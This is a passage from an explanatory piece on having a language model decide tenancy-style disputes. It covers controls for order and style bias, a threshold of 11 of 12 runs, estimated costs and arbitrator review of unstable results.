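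| A neutral person lists the issues and states who must prove what, and both parties comment | Framing of the question | Framing within the accounts |
| The model must cite an exhibit for each finding of fact, or state that there is none | Detail without evidence | Evidence that a party left out, and misread exhibits |
| The model decides the case in both orders and with both forms of the question, three times each | Order, random variation and the direction of the question | Length, style and any shared error |
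| The model repeats all 12 runs with both submissions in one plain style | Style, by exposing its effect | Errors in the rewriting |
| An arbitrator checks a stable result against the originals, and decides an unstable case without seeing the model's verdicts | Some remaining errors | The arbitrator's own biases |

The tribunal decides in advance that the same party must win at least 11 of the 12 runs on the original submissions and most of the runs on the plain versions. A model that chose at random would reach 11 out of 12 in less than 1% of cases. If order alone decided, the result would be 6 to 6. But the rule would send some fairly clear cases to arbitrators, because a model that favoured the same party in 90% of runs would meet the 11-run threshold only about two thirds of the time.

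The computing cost is modest. Soumik paid about 1.5 cents per comparison of two runs for the combined strategy with Claude Sonnet 4, so 24 runs would cost about 18 cents. Submissions with exhibits are much longer than chatbot answers, but even at a hundred times that price, the runs would cost $18. Most of the expense would be the time people spend on the list of issues and the final check.

Suppose the landlord wins all 12 runs on the original submissions but only five of 12 on the plain versions. The case goes to the arbitrator, who first compares the two sets of texts. If the plain version of the tenant's account has the same meaning as the original, the landlord's writing probably helped him. If the rewriting made her sound certain of something she was only almost sure of, it may have helped her instead. Either way, the arbitrator decides from the original forms and the photographs.
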